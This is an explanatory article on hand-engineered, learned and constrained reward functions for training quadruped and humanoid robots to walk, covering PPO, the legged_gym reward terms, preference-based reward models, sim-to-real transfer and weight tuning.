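# Hand-engineered and learned reward functions for training robot locomotion

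## How a reward function trains a robot to walk

A reward function is a formula that scores a robot's behaviour at every instant. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, trying actions and adjusting itself to raise its later scores. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning as one of the two dominant ways to control legged robots. The other is optimal control, which plans motions with an explicit model of the robot's physics. The trained robot does what scores well, even if that isn't what people meant by walking, so a lot depends on who or what supplies the reward function. Engineers usually write it by hand as a weighted sum of terms. It can also come from recordings of animals, from demonstrations, from judgements about which of two behaviours is better, or from a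 language model that writes it as code.

### The robot and its policy

The Unitree Go1 is a typical research quadruped. It weighs 12 kg, reaches 3.7 m/s and has 12 motor-driven joints, with up to 35.55 N·m of torque at the knee, according to *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree GO1* (2026). In each leg, one joint moves the leg sideways at the hip, one swings it forwards and backwards from the hip, and one bends the knee. Encoders measure the joint angles, an inertial measurement unit measures the trunk's rotation and acceleration, and some versions have force sensors in the feet.

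The policy is the neural network that maps these readings to joint commands. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained one for a real Go1. It takes in 48 numbers: the trunk's velocity (3), its rate of rotation (3), the direction of gravity relative to the trunk (3), the operator's command for speed and turning rate (3), the angle and angular velocity of every joint (24), and the policy's own previous output (12). Out come 12 target angles, one per joint. A simple controller turns each target into a torque, much as a spring and a damper would:

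$$\tau = k_p(a - \theta) - k_d\,\dot{\theta}$$

Here $a$ is the target angle, $\theta$ is the measured angle, and $\dot{\theta}$ is its rate of change, while $k_p$ sets the stiffness and $k_d$ sets the damping. The policy typically issues new targets 50 times a second, and the controller updates the torque up to 1,000 times a second. The policy network can be small. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) controlled a Unitree Go2 with a network of three layers of 128 units each.

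### Acting, scoring, updating

An untrained policy falls over almost at once and needs millions of steps of practice, so engineers do most of the training in simulation. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a quadruped from ANYbotics, on a single graphics card, and much later work builds on its code. Fifty times per simulated second, the shared policy reads each copy's sensors and picks an action, with some randomness so that the copies try different things. The simulator moves the robots and the reward function scores the result. After 24 steps, the algorithm has 98,304 scored steps to learn from. It makes the actions that turned out well more likely, discards the data and collects a new batch. Copies return to a starting pose when they fall or after 20 simulated seconds.

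After 1,500 of these rounds, which took under 20 minutes, the simulated ANYmal climbed stairs with 20 cm steps almost without fail. By then the copies had together practiced for some 147 million time steps, equal to about 34 days for a single robot. The speed matters for reward design because anyone who changes a reward has to train again to see the effect.

What the algorithm tries to maximize is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

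$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. Rudin's team uses 0.99, as do Dowdy and Chagas Vaz. At 50 time steps a second, a reward one second away then counts for $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 0.01. If a steady walk earns 1 point per time step indefinitely, its return is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. A lunge that earns 1.5 points per time step but ends in a fall after one second, with no reward afterwards, returns about 59, so training would favour the walk. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walk returns 10 and the lunge about 15, so training would favour the lunge.

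The usual algorithm for the update is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each situation. The amount by which an action beat that prediction is its advantage, $A$. Actions with a positive advantage should become more likely and the rest less likely, and the danger is overdoing this on one noisy batch. PPO therefore takes the ratio $\rho$ of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and maximizes the average of

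$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a good action more than 20% more likely does not increase the objective any further. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The unclipped version averaged −0.39 because it failed very badly on one task. PPO discards its data after each update, which is a minor drawback in simulation but a serious one on a real robot. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, call PPO the de facto standard for legged robots and attribute this to its stability across thousands of parallel copies. They also modified soft actor-critic, a rival algorithm that reuses old data, until it matched PPO on seven legged robots, using reward functions that other engineers had designed for PPO.

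### Why "walk well" is hard to write down

People can easily recognize good walking but struggle to write a formula for it. An engineer wants the robot to track the commanded speed, keep its balance, move smoothly, use little energy and avoid damaging itself, but these aims conflict. Recovering quickly from a stumble takes abrupt, forceful movement, which a penalty on abrupt movement discourages. A heavy penalty on torque encourages the robot to stand nearly still. Leaving the penalties out is no better. Ha's survey describes a simulated humanoid, rewarded for moving forward, that glided along by oscillating its joints at high frequency, which could not work on hardware.

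The common compromise is a weighted sum, $r = \sum_i c_i r_i$, and much of the work is in choosing the weights $c_i$. Rudin and colleagues' policies always settled into a trot, but often dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low until the researchers retuned the weights. In earlier training runs by Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, the policy drove joints to their limits for a single time step. They added a penalty with a weight of 100, compared with 5 for tracking the commanded speed, and another penalty on foot force to protect the hardware from hard landings. None of these weights came from a theory of walking. *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes reward design as a key bottleneck, with most researchers tuning the weights by experiment and justifying them through ablations (removing a part and seeing what gets worse).

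A high score is also hard to interpret, since every reward function has its own scale. *LoComposition* (2026), a study of energy-efficient walking, leaves raw reward values out when it compares policies trained on different rewards. It uses velocity tracking, success in crossing terrain, violations of operating limits, and cost of transport, which is energy used divided by weight times distance:

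$$\mathrm{CoT} = \frac{E}{m g d}$$

A 12 kg robot weighs about 118 newtons, so if it uses 118 joules per metre, its cost of transport is 1. A lower value means greater efficiency, and dividing by weight makes robots of different sizes comparable.

### Where the reward comes from

In a hand-written reward, an engineer chooses both the terms and the weights. Most work on locomotion uses one.

A learned reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that researchers fit to data. The data can be motion clips. If the clips show a real dog, for instance, the model scores how closely the robot's movement resembles the dog's. Such a model often supplies only the style reward, which governs how the robot moves, while hand-written terms cover the task. The data can also be demonstrations of the task, from which researchers infer a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. This is called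 inverse reinforcement learning. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) stress that the problem has no unique answer, because many rewards make the same behaviour optimal.

Demonstrations are of little use when nobody can perform the behaviour. A person cannot easily demonstrate a gait for a body with four legs and 12 motors, but can judge one much more easily. A reward model can therefore also be learned from comparisons, in which a person or another model looks at two recorded behaviours and picks the better one.

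A language model can also write the reward as program code from a description of the task. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes two systems that do this, Eureka and Text2Reward. Generated reward code falls between hand-engineered and learned rewards. A person can read and edit its terms and weights, as with a hand-written reward, but no engineer chose them, and they were not fitted to data as a learned reward model is. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) compares Text2Reward with a standard hand-written reward on one simulated robot, using the same network, PPO settings and training conditions so that only the source of the reward differs.

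### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the standard method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Three processes run at the same time. The policy produces behaviour and trains on the current reward model. A person answers preference queries, each showing two clips one to two seconds long. The reward model is updated to fit the answers so far. People took three to five seconds per query, so the 700 queries used on simulated robot tasks took less than an hour.

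A choice between two clips is not yet a score, and the Bradley–Terry model makes the connection. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the rewards that the model assigns to the two clips, summed over their time steps. The probability that the person prefers the first clip is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Summed scores of 3 and 2 give a probability of 0.73, and equal scores give 0.5. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. Training picks the reward model that makes the recorded answers most probable, by minimizing the cross-entropy loss

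$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \big[\, y \log P(1 \succ 2) + (1-y)\log P(2 \succ 1) \,\big]$$

where the sum runs over all queries, $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if the second, and ½ for a tie. In the example, a person who chooses the first clip adds 0.31 to the loss and one who chooses the second adds 1.31, which pushes the model to narrow or reverse the gap. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still uses the same formula and loss. Christiano and colleagues made one correction for human error: they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that no gap in scores, however large, implies certainty.

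The formula depends only on differences in reward between clips, so adding the same constant to the reward for every time step doesn't change the predicted preferences when the clips are equally long. Christiano's team fixed the constant by rescaling the rewards to an average of zero. The constant can matter a good deal for a walking robot when a fall ends the attempt. If the reward for every step is negative, falling early reduces the total penalty, whereas if it is always positive, the robot earns more by staying upright, however badly it walks.

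### Reward hacking, and two meanings of transfer

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward function through behaviour its designer did not want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* as optimizing an imperfect proxy for the true goal while doing poorly on that goal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the term to both hand-specified and learned proxies.

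Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy in simulation and then running it on a physical robot. The reward function is used only in simulation. Dao and Fern could not compute theirs on the real Go2 because it needs quantities such as foot contact and body velocity that were unavailable on the hardware, so they measured by hand where the robot ended up. Simulators capture some physical effects badly or not at all, such as motors heating up, signals arriving late and rubbery feet deforming. The standard remedy is domain randomization, which varies friction, mass, motor strength and similar properties during training so that the policy tolerates the real values. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz varied foot friction between 0.4 and 1.1 and the mass of the robot's parts between 0.8 and 1.3 times the nominal value, and gave the simulated robot a random shove every 10 to 15 seconds. They also needed a neural-network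 model of the real motors, because transfer went poorly without it. Their Go1 reached 2.0 m/s and stayed on its feet through three kicks of increasing force.

Wider randomization ranges prolong training and can make the policy overly cautious, and a gap between simulation and reality remains. Dao and Fern trained a Go2 to walk on its hind legs, and it hardly drifted in simulation. When commanded to walk two metres sideways, however, the real robot finished 1.2 metres too far forward.

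Reward transfer means reusing a reward function to train a new policy on another terrain, task or robot. Hand-written rewards can transfer fairly well. Rudin's team reused theirs unchanged on a different model of ANYmal and reduced the torque penalties for the much lighter Unitree A1. For the two-legged robot Cassie, they added a term for standing on one foot.

Learned reward models are harder to reuse when the robot or the ground changes. Fu and colleagues explain that a model fitted to demonstrations may reward an action because it led somewhere useful in the original setting, and keep rewarding it after a change means that it leads somewhere else. They propose making the reward depend only on the robot's state and not on its actions. Their guarantee assumes that the true reward also has this form, but a walking reward that penalizes jerky commands does not. *Open Problems and Fundamental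 Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also cites settings in which a learned reward model failed to train a new agent from scratch. Demonstrations gathered under several different dynamics help to separate the goal from the surroundings, but they take a lot of work to collect. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by choosing which dynamics to collect them under, based on where the reward is still uncertain.

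## The standard hand-written reward, term by term

Much work on walking robots copies or adapts a single hand-written reward. It comes from legged_gym, the open-source training code that Rudin and colleagues released with their 2021 paper. The reward has nine terms, compared with two in a reward published three years earlier.

### From two terms to ten

A reward can be as short as distance minus energy. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained the Minitaur, a quadruped with two motors per leg, on exactly that:

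$$r = \Delta x - wE, \qquad E = |\tau\cdot\dot{\theta}|\,\Delta t$$

Here $\Delta x$ is how far the body moves in the desired direction during one time step, and $E$ is the energy the motors use in that step, calculated from their torques $\tau$, their speeds $\dot{\theta}$ and the length of the step $\Delta t$. With the weight $w$ at 0.008, each joule used cancels the reward for 8 mm of movement, so a robot that used 125 joules per metre would receive zero net reward. The team never tuned $w$, because learning worked over a wide range of values. The Minitaur learned to gallop in simulation, and the physical robot then galloped too.

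The formula could be this short partly because the engineers had built their knowledge into other parts of the training setup. The policy chose how far each leg swung and extended, within bounds that kept the legs from hitting other parts of the body. An attempt ended once the body tilted more than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). For trotting, the team also supplied a reference motion, and the policy only made corrections to it. The reward was for running in one direction, with no commanded speed or turning rate.

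*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used ten terms for the Unitree A1, which has 12 motors. The only positive term was $20\min(v_x, 0.35)$, where $v_x$ is the forward speed, so going faster than 0.35 m/s earned nothing extra. The other nine penalized sideways movement and turning (weight 21), mechanical work (0.002), sudden changes in the force on the feet (0.02), changes in torque (0.001), large actions (0.07), joint speed (0.002), roll and pitch (1.5), vertical speed (2.0), and feet that slid while on the ground (0.8). The penalties on work and foot force came from research on how animals spend energy, and the team found them critical for realistic gaits. The team trained on uneven ground instead of adding terms for lifting the feet and resisting pushes.

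### The nine terms

The legged_gym reward is for a robot that takes orders. Its two positive terms compare the robot's actual speed and turning rate with the commanded ones, through the function

$$\phi(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{0.25}\right)$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The table gives the weights from the 2021 paper beside those of a later version, which Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, used on a simulated Unitree Go2 as the expert baseline for a learned reward model. The code multiplies every weight by the length of a time step, 0.02 seconds in the original, so the weights amount to points per second. The last column draws partly on *Case Study*, a programmer's notes on the code.

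| Term | Formula | Rudin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | $\phi(\mathbf{v}^*_{xy}-\mathbf{v}_{xy})$ | 1 | 1 | Ignoring the commanded speed |
| Turning tracking | $\phi(\omega^*_z-\omega_z)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | Ignoring the commanded turn |
| Vertical speed | $v_z^2$ | −4 | −2 | Bouncing up and down |
| Roll and pitch rate | $\lVert\boldsymbol{\omega}_{xy}\rVert^2$ | −0.05 | −0.05 | Rocking and vibrating |
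| Joint motion | $\lVert\ddot{\mathbf{q}}\rVert^2+\lVert\dot{\mathbf{q}}\rVert^2$ | −0.001 | −0.00000025 (acceleration only) | Jerky joints |
| Torque | $\lVert\boldsymbol{\tau}\rVert^2$ | −0.00002 | −0.00001 | Straining the motors, wasting energy |
| Change in joint targets | squared change | −0.25 | −0.01 | Twitchy commands |
| Collisions | number of contacts | −0.001 | −1 | Knees and shanks hitting things |
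| Foot air time | $\sum(t_{\text{air}}-0.5)$ | 2 | 1 (with $\sum t_{\text{air}}$) | Dragging the feet, tiny steps |
| Joint limits | limit exceeded | none | −10 | Driving joints to their stops |

None of the original nine terms directly penalizes falling. An attempt ends when the robot's trunk touches something, and the loss of future reward is usually enough to discourage falls.

Some of the weights differ greatly between the two columns. If all 12 joints accelerate at 30 rad/s², the peak for a joint swinging about 0.2 radians either way twice a second, the paper's weight of 0.001 would deduct 10.8 points a second, seven times the most that the tracking terms can add. The later weight would deduct 0.003. For collisions, the later weight is a thousand times larger than the paper's. Two other versions of the reward match the later weights on both terms: the A1 version in the reinforcement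 learning library MushroomRL (*Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking*) and the one that Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) list in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. Anyone who rebuilt the reward from the paper's table alone would probably be training with a quite different reward from the one in the code.

The list has kept growing. Escontrela's version has 13 terms besides tracking, including penalties for a tilted trunk (0.01), for ending an attempt by falling (0.5), for exceeding the torque limits (0.0002) and for landing too hard (1). Most penalize behaviour that appears when the reward leaves something unspecified. With the tracking terms alone, for example, the simulated robot moved by vibrating its legs violently.

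### What the air-time term actually rewards

Papers abbreviate the foot air-time term most often. Rudin's paper gives it as the sum of $t_{\text{air}}-0.5$ over the feet, where $t_{\text{air}}$ is the number of seconds a foot has spent off the ground. Applied literally at every time step, that formula would penalize a robot standing on all four feet by 4 points a second.

In MushroomRL's version, a timer measures how long each foot has been in the air. When the foot lands, the robot receives a reward of $t_{\text{air}}-0.5$ once and the timer resets. A foot counts as being on the ground if it pressed down with more than 1 newton at this time step or the previous one, so momentary breaks in contact don't affect the timer. If the commanded speed is 0.1 m/s or less, the term is zero.

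This means the term penalizes short steps as well as rewarding long ones. A trot in which every foot swings for 0.25 seconds, twice a second, has eight landings a second, each worth −0.25. With a weight of 1 and a time step of 0.02 seconds, the total is −0.04 points a second. The simplified formula, $\sum t_{\text{air}}$ at every time step, would give the same trot +0.25 points a second. It would also give 50 points to a robot that held one foot up for ten seconds, compared with 15 for ten seconds of perfect tracking. Under the version in the code, that robot would earn 0.19 points, and only when the foot landed. Chen and colleagues print the simplified formula, but they built their simulation on legged_gym, so their code may well give the reward at landing too.

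This rule penalizes short steps but not keeping the feet on the ground, so the term alone does little to encourage a shuffling robot to begin stepping. In *How to tune feet_air_time weight for reward*, an online discussion among users of a related simulator, one participant is trying to use the air-time term to fix a small quadruped that walks but tends not to lift its feet. The thread also includes a complaint that the exact reward parameters from legged_gym don't carry over to the newer code. These reports are anecdotal, but later rewards do soften the rule. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, the documentation for a descendant of legged_gym, lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds. *Around the World* (2026), which describes a 270-gram quadruped, counts only the time above 0.5 seconds, so short steps aren't penalized.

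### When standing still pays

If the command is to walk straight ahead at 1.0 m/s and the robot stands still, its error is 1.0 m/s and the speed-tracking term is $e^{-1/0.25} = e^{-4} \approx 0.02$. If the command is 0.3 m/s, standing still gives $e^{-0.09/0.25} \approx 0.70$. The robot also receives the full 0.5 for turning, because the command is not to turn and it isn't turning. Its total is 1.20 points a second out of a possible 1.50, so learning to walk perfectly would add only 0.30.

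Walking also incurs penalties that offset some of that gain. If the trunk bobs by 1 cm either way four times a second, the average squared vertical speed is about 0.03 m²/s², and the penalty is 0.13 points a second at the original weight of 4, or 0.06 at the later weight of 2. The torque penalty is much smaller. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) measured an average torque of 8.23 N·m on ANYmal under a learned policy, and 11.7 N·m under an older controller that relied on an explicit model of the robot. If all 12 joints applied 8.23 N·m, the squared torques would add up to 813 and the penalty would be 0.016 points a second. Standing takes torque too, so walking would add less than that to the penalty.

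A good walker therefore still scores slightly more than a motionless robot at 0.3 m/s, but an untrained policy does not. Suppose the untrained policy lurches about with the same speed error as the motionless robot, while its trunk moves vertically at 0.3 m/s and each of its outputs jumps by one unit per time step (a quarter of a radian in MushroomRL's code). At the later weights, it loses 0.18 points a second for the vertical motion and 0.12 for the jumps in output, and it risks a fall. Small movements away from standing lower the score before they raise it, and PPO changes the policy in small steps.

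The choice of commands gives some protection against a robot earning reward by standing still. MushroomRL's code draws the forward and sideways speeds at random between −1 and 1 m/s, and sets the command to zero if the combined speed is 0.2 m/s or less. Averaged over all those commands, a motionless robot earns about 0.20 of the 1.0 available for speed tracking. *Around the World* instead makes $\phi$ stricter by replacing 0.25 with 0.005, so standing still earns practically nothing at a command of 0.3 m/s. But a robot that reaches 0.1 m/s under the same command earns only 0.0003, so the reward does little to reinforce early attempts at walking.

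Robots do freeze in practice. When Kumar and colleagues trained on their full reward from the start, the robot learned to stay in place. Their forward term gives nothing for standing still and up to 7 for walking, so the penalties on joint movement were enough to cause this even without a forgiving tracking term. The training method can also affect whether a robot freezes. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* compares two methods on the same terrain with the same reward. The simulated robot walked under basic PPO, but under the other method it lasted through its attempts by standing still.

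The code also sets any negative total to zero, so the robot can never gain by falling early. But all behaviours below zero then score the same, so the policy gets no signal that a bad attempt is better than a terrible one.

### Train, watch, adjust, retrain

Engineers tune these weights iteratively. *Tutorial 6*, a guide on a robotics forum, advises starting with the main task terms, such as speed tracking and staying upright. The engineer then watches the robot and adds an air-time term to get the feet off the ground, then other gait and contact terms to improve the walk. LeggedGym-Ex recommends starting with small penalties and adjusting them by experiment. Its typical weights are 0.001 to 0.1 for smoothness and 0.0001 to 0.01 for energy, hundredfold ranges that still leave much of the tuning to do.

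Curricula, which make training harder in stages, help prevent freezing. Kumar's team began with very small penalties and strengthened them on a fixed schedule, an approach taken from Hwangbo and colleagues. Newer systems also increase penalties during training. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025), whose robot can walk on three or four legs, starts its smoothness and effort terms at zero and raises them steadily over the first 10,000 training steps. In *GeCCo* (2025), which trains a policy to place the robot's feet on specified contact points, the penalties start at zero and grow with the difficulty level the robot has reached.

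Rudin's team uses a terrain curriculum and keeps the reward the same throughout training. Each simulated robot starts on easy ground, such as stairs with 5 cm steps, and moves up a level when it walks off the edge of its 8-metre square. It moves down if it covers less than half the distance required by its command. A robot that finishes the hardest level is sent to a random level so that it can still walk on easier ground.

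Papers seldom report how much tuning a reward took, but the *Agent-Driven* study logs more than 70 training runs in 14 rounds on one simulated quadruped, the DHAV1. A language model made most of the adjustments, but a person tuning the same reward would have faced the same problems. At first, penalties on posture and effort cancelled the tracking reward almost immediately. In round 7, the model added four terms from another codebase, including one for a diagonal gait, and made some penalties so harsh that the robot fell onto its trunk in every attempt. In round 8, moderate penalties and stronger gait and tracking terms reduced the speed error to 0.29. Four more rounds of changes, such as raising the penalty on uneven air time from 4 to 6, reduced it to 0.263, and the last two rounds brought no further improvement.

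In this log, excessive penalties ruined the policy, while four rounds of fine-tuning near a good setting improved tracking by only about 9%. The average reward rose from about 7 to 116, but the reward weights changed along the way, so the increase is weak evidence of a better policy. The model also spent several rounds finding out why the simulator kept hanging on terrain with boxes and stairs. All of this comes from one robot in simulation, though the model reran the best setting and got similar results.

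Each pass through the loop has become much faster. In 2019, training in Hwangbo's study took up to 11 hours on a desktop computer. Rudin's team later needed about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and at that speed 70 runs would take about a day, plus the time to watch the results. Tuning a reward is tedious, but the work it replaced was worse. Hwangbo and colleagues wrote that highly trained engineers spent months building and tuning the older modular controllers for every new robot, and sometimes for every new manoeuvre. Reward tuning can also be automated. For example, the method in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adjusts the reward's weights during training.

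### How far the weights carry

The reward weights carry over well between similar robots. Rudin's team could keep theirs even for an ANYmal with an arm that made it about 20% heavier. *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* (2025) uses one set of weights for all its policies, which end up with similar gaits.

Of the reward weights, the torque weight changes most between robots of different sizes. Rudin's team reduced the torque penalties for the A1, which weighs a quarter as much as ANYmal, yet MushroomRL's version for the A1 has a torque weight of 0.0002, ten times the value in the team's table for ANYmal. These are consistent because a robot a quarter as heavy needs at most about a quarter of the torque, and the penalty squares the torque, so the sum of squares is at most about a sixteenth as large. Even with a torque weight ten times larger, the A1 therefore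 receives a smaller torque penalty than ANYmal.

The same reasoning applies to the torque weight in *Around the World*, which is 10, or 50,000 times the A1's. At 270 grams, the robot is about 44 times lighter than a 12 kg A1. If the two had the same shape, the smaller robot would be about 3.5 times shorter, its torques would be about 157 times smaller, and their squares about 25,000 times smaller. Keeping the penalty the same size would therefore take a weight roughly tens of thousands of times the A1's. The two robots aren't the same shape, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that much of the apparent difference between published weights comes from units and scale. Expressing torque as a fraction of body weight times leg length would remove a good part of that difference.

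Escontrela and colleagues argue that hand-designed rewards take substantial expertise and delicate tuning, and often don't generalize across robots and tasks. Rudin's experience supports this, since the two-legged Cassie needed an extra reward term before it would walk. When a small reward does work widely, something else is often controlling the gait. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) keeps a minimal reward and its earlier weights for 11 gaits and every terrain, but a set of linked oscillators fixes the order in which the feet move, and the policy sets only the oscillators' amplitude and frequency. Even so, walking on two legs required an extra term for body pitch, with a weight of 5. The paper also states that its ranking of the gaits depends on the reward weights.

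### Why engineers still write rewards by hand

A hand-written reward needs no motion clips, demonstrations or answers to preference queries, so training can start as soon as there is a simulated robot. It also takes little compute, since each term is a few lines of arithmetic and there is no second network to train or query. Rudin found that computing the rewards and the policy's inputs together took less time than simulating the physics.

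A hand-written reward can also produce policies that work outdoors. Kumar's A1 robot crossed sand, mud, tall grass and hiking trails without a failure. It also got down a flight of steps on a trail in 70% of trials, although its training included no stairs. A second network contributed to these results by inferring conditions such as the payload and the slipperiness of the ground from the robot's recent movements.

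The main advantage of a hand-written reward is that an engineer can inspect each term and change it without touching the rest. LeggedGym-Ex logs every term separately, which makes it easy to see whether one is dominating the others. *Bridge the Gap* (2025), a study of quadrupeds walking on an oscillating bridge, reuses an existing set of terms and weights and edits a single symmetry term to produce a trot, a pace or a bound. Removing that term leaves the policy free to find its own gait. Another term keeps the trunk at a height of 0.325 metres, and on a moving bridge the designer must choose whether to measure that height from the bridge or from the ground. *Bridge the Gap* trains a policy for each.

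A reward term can be easy to read and still not do what its name suggests. One example in LeggedGym-Ex is a gait-symmetry term that penalizes the robot whenever its left and right legs are in different positions at the same moment. The left and right front legs alternate in a trot, so this term would discourage the gait that Rudin's policies always settled into, and would favour bounding. The same page has an example of how to avoid reward hacking. According to a comment, the improved version requires "active stepping", but the code checks only whether the command is above 0.1 m/s and uses no information about the feet. Anyone who reads the few lines involved can see both mistakes, whereas the same faults would not be visible this way in a learned reward model.

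## Hand-written rewards with fewer weights to tune

Many of the penalties in a legged_gym-style reward stand in for requirements that an engineer could state directly, such as keeping torque within the motors' limits, keeping the knees off the ground, and making the battery last. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the engineer has to find by experiment a weight for each penalty that makes the robot meet the requirement. Several methods reduce this tuning without replacing the hand-written reward with a learned one.

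### Limits in place of penalties

*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) keeps only three reward terms: the error in speed and turning rate, the squared torque, and the smoothness of the joint targets. It uses eleven constraints in place of the others. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest return among those that stay within set limits.

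Some limits cap how often something happens. Joints may exceed their permitted angles, speeds or torques at most 2.5% of the time, and the limit is the same for knees or trunk touching the ground. The feet may be out of step with a prescribed trot up to 25% of the time. Other limits apply to averages and have physical units. For most of the robots, a foot must rise at least 7 cm in each swing, and feet on the ground must slide at less than 0.2 m/s.

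To enforce the limits, the algorithm adds a logarithmic barrier to the return:

$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k - C_k(\pi)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $C_k$ is its cost on constraint $k$, $d_k$ is the limit, and $t$ is a constant set to 100. The slope of the barrier is $1/\big(t(d_k - C_k)\big)$. When the margin $d_k - C_k$ is 0.5, the slope is 0.02, and when the margin is 0.01, the slope is 1, so a constraint hardly affects training until the robot gets close to the limit. An untrained policy breaks many of the limits, which would leave the logarithm undefined. The algorithm therefore moves each broken limit to just above the current cost and tightens it as the cost falls.

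The team trained six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas in simulation, with masses from 11 to 135 kg, and all seven stayed within every limit. Of the three reward weights, only the torque weight changed between robots. Two of the quadrupeds, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, then walked on real stairs, slippery hills and piles of planks. In 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo, the joints exceeded their angle limits 0.7% of the time, their speed limits 0.1% and their torque limits 0.2%.

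Limits also carried over between robots better than penalties did. The team tuned a conventional 12-term reward for Raibo and reused it on ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. The resulting policy tracked commands poorly and held its hips far from their normal position, because the posture penalty was too small relative to the other terms. The constrained version tracked about equally well on both robots. But on Raibo, the 12-term reward did better, with a tracking error of 0.36 against 0.50. Replacing the squared tracking error with the usual exponential function reduced the constrained version's error to 0.37, so the form of the task reward still matters.

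Kim and colleagues also recorded a small tuning exercise. They started with a reward for moving forward at 1 m/s or more with little torque. The resulting robot scraped its body, slid its feet and did not follow the desired trot. Fixing this with penalties took nine rounds of training. The penalty on body contact worked only after they raised its weight from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000. A weight of 10,000 on sliding reduced the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so they had to lower it again. With constraints, they needed only three rounds, one for each limit, and the final speed reward was slightly higher (0.92 against 0.87). The team chose the size of each step, so the comparison of nine rounds to three is only illustrative.

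### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The older way to enforce a limit is a Lagrange multiplier, which is a penalty weight that the algorithm sets. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, used one to limit the energy consumption of BRUCE, a humanoid 70 cm tall that weighs 4.8 kg. If $C$ is the energy that the policy uses and $b$ is the limit, the policy is trained to maximize

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - b\big)$$

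and after each round of training the multiplier changes by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(C - b)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a small step size. For the policy, this is the same as an ordinary reward with an energy penalty of weight $\lambda$. The difference is that the engineer chooses $b$, in joules, and the algorithm finds $\lambda$. With a limit of 60 J and a step size of 0.001, a policy that uses 100 J raises the multiplier by 0.04 in that round. Once consumption drops below 60 J the multiplier shrinks, and it returns to zero if the robot would stay below the limit anyway.

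For comparison, the team trained BRUCE with ordinary PPO and nine fixed energy weights between 0.001 and 0.1. None worked well, because low weights didn't save energy and high weights made the robot unstable. With the multiplier, training settled at 60 J over a 24-second attempt, an average of 2.5 watts, and the robot rarely fell. On the real BRUCE, the policy trained with the multiplier used about 2.3 times less energy than the PPO policy and about 6 times less than a controller that plans with an explicit model. The multiplier probably works better partly because it starts at zero and the energy penalty grows during training, much as in the penalty curriculum that Kumar's team set by hand.

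The two teams disagree about which mechanism is better. Kim and colleagues describe Lagrangian methods as often unstable and sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. Huang and colleagues found that the Lagrangian method worked better on BRUCE. Depending on its coefficient, a standard logarithmic barrier either failed to keep the robot within the energy limit or made it too cautious. Their barrier lacked the adjustable limits that Kim's team had added, and they used two constraints, compared with eleven in Kim's study. When they tried larger sets of constraints on BRUCE, including the set from Kim's paper, training became less stable. They suggest that a humanoid has far fewer ways to satisfy many limits at once than a quadruped does.

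Limits can also be enforced through termination. In *CaT* (2024), any violation carries a chance of termination, which takes away all the robot's future reward. If a robot walking steadily would earn 100 more points, a violation with a 10% chance of termination lowers its expected return by about 10 points. The penalty therefore scales automatically with the robot's expected future reward, provided that reward is positive.

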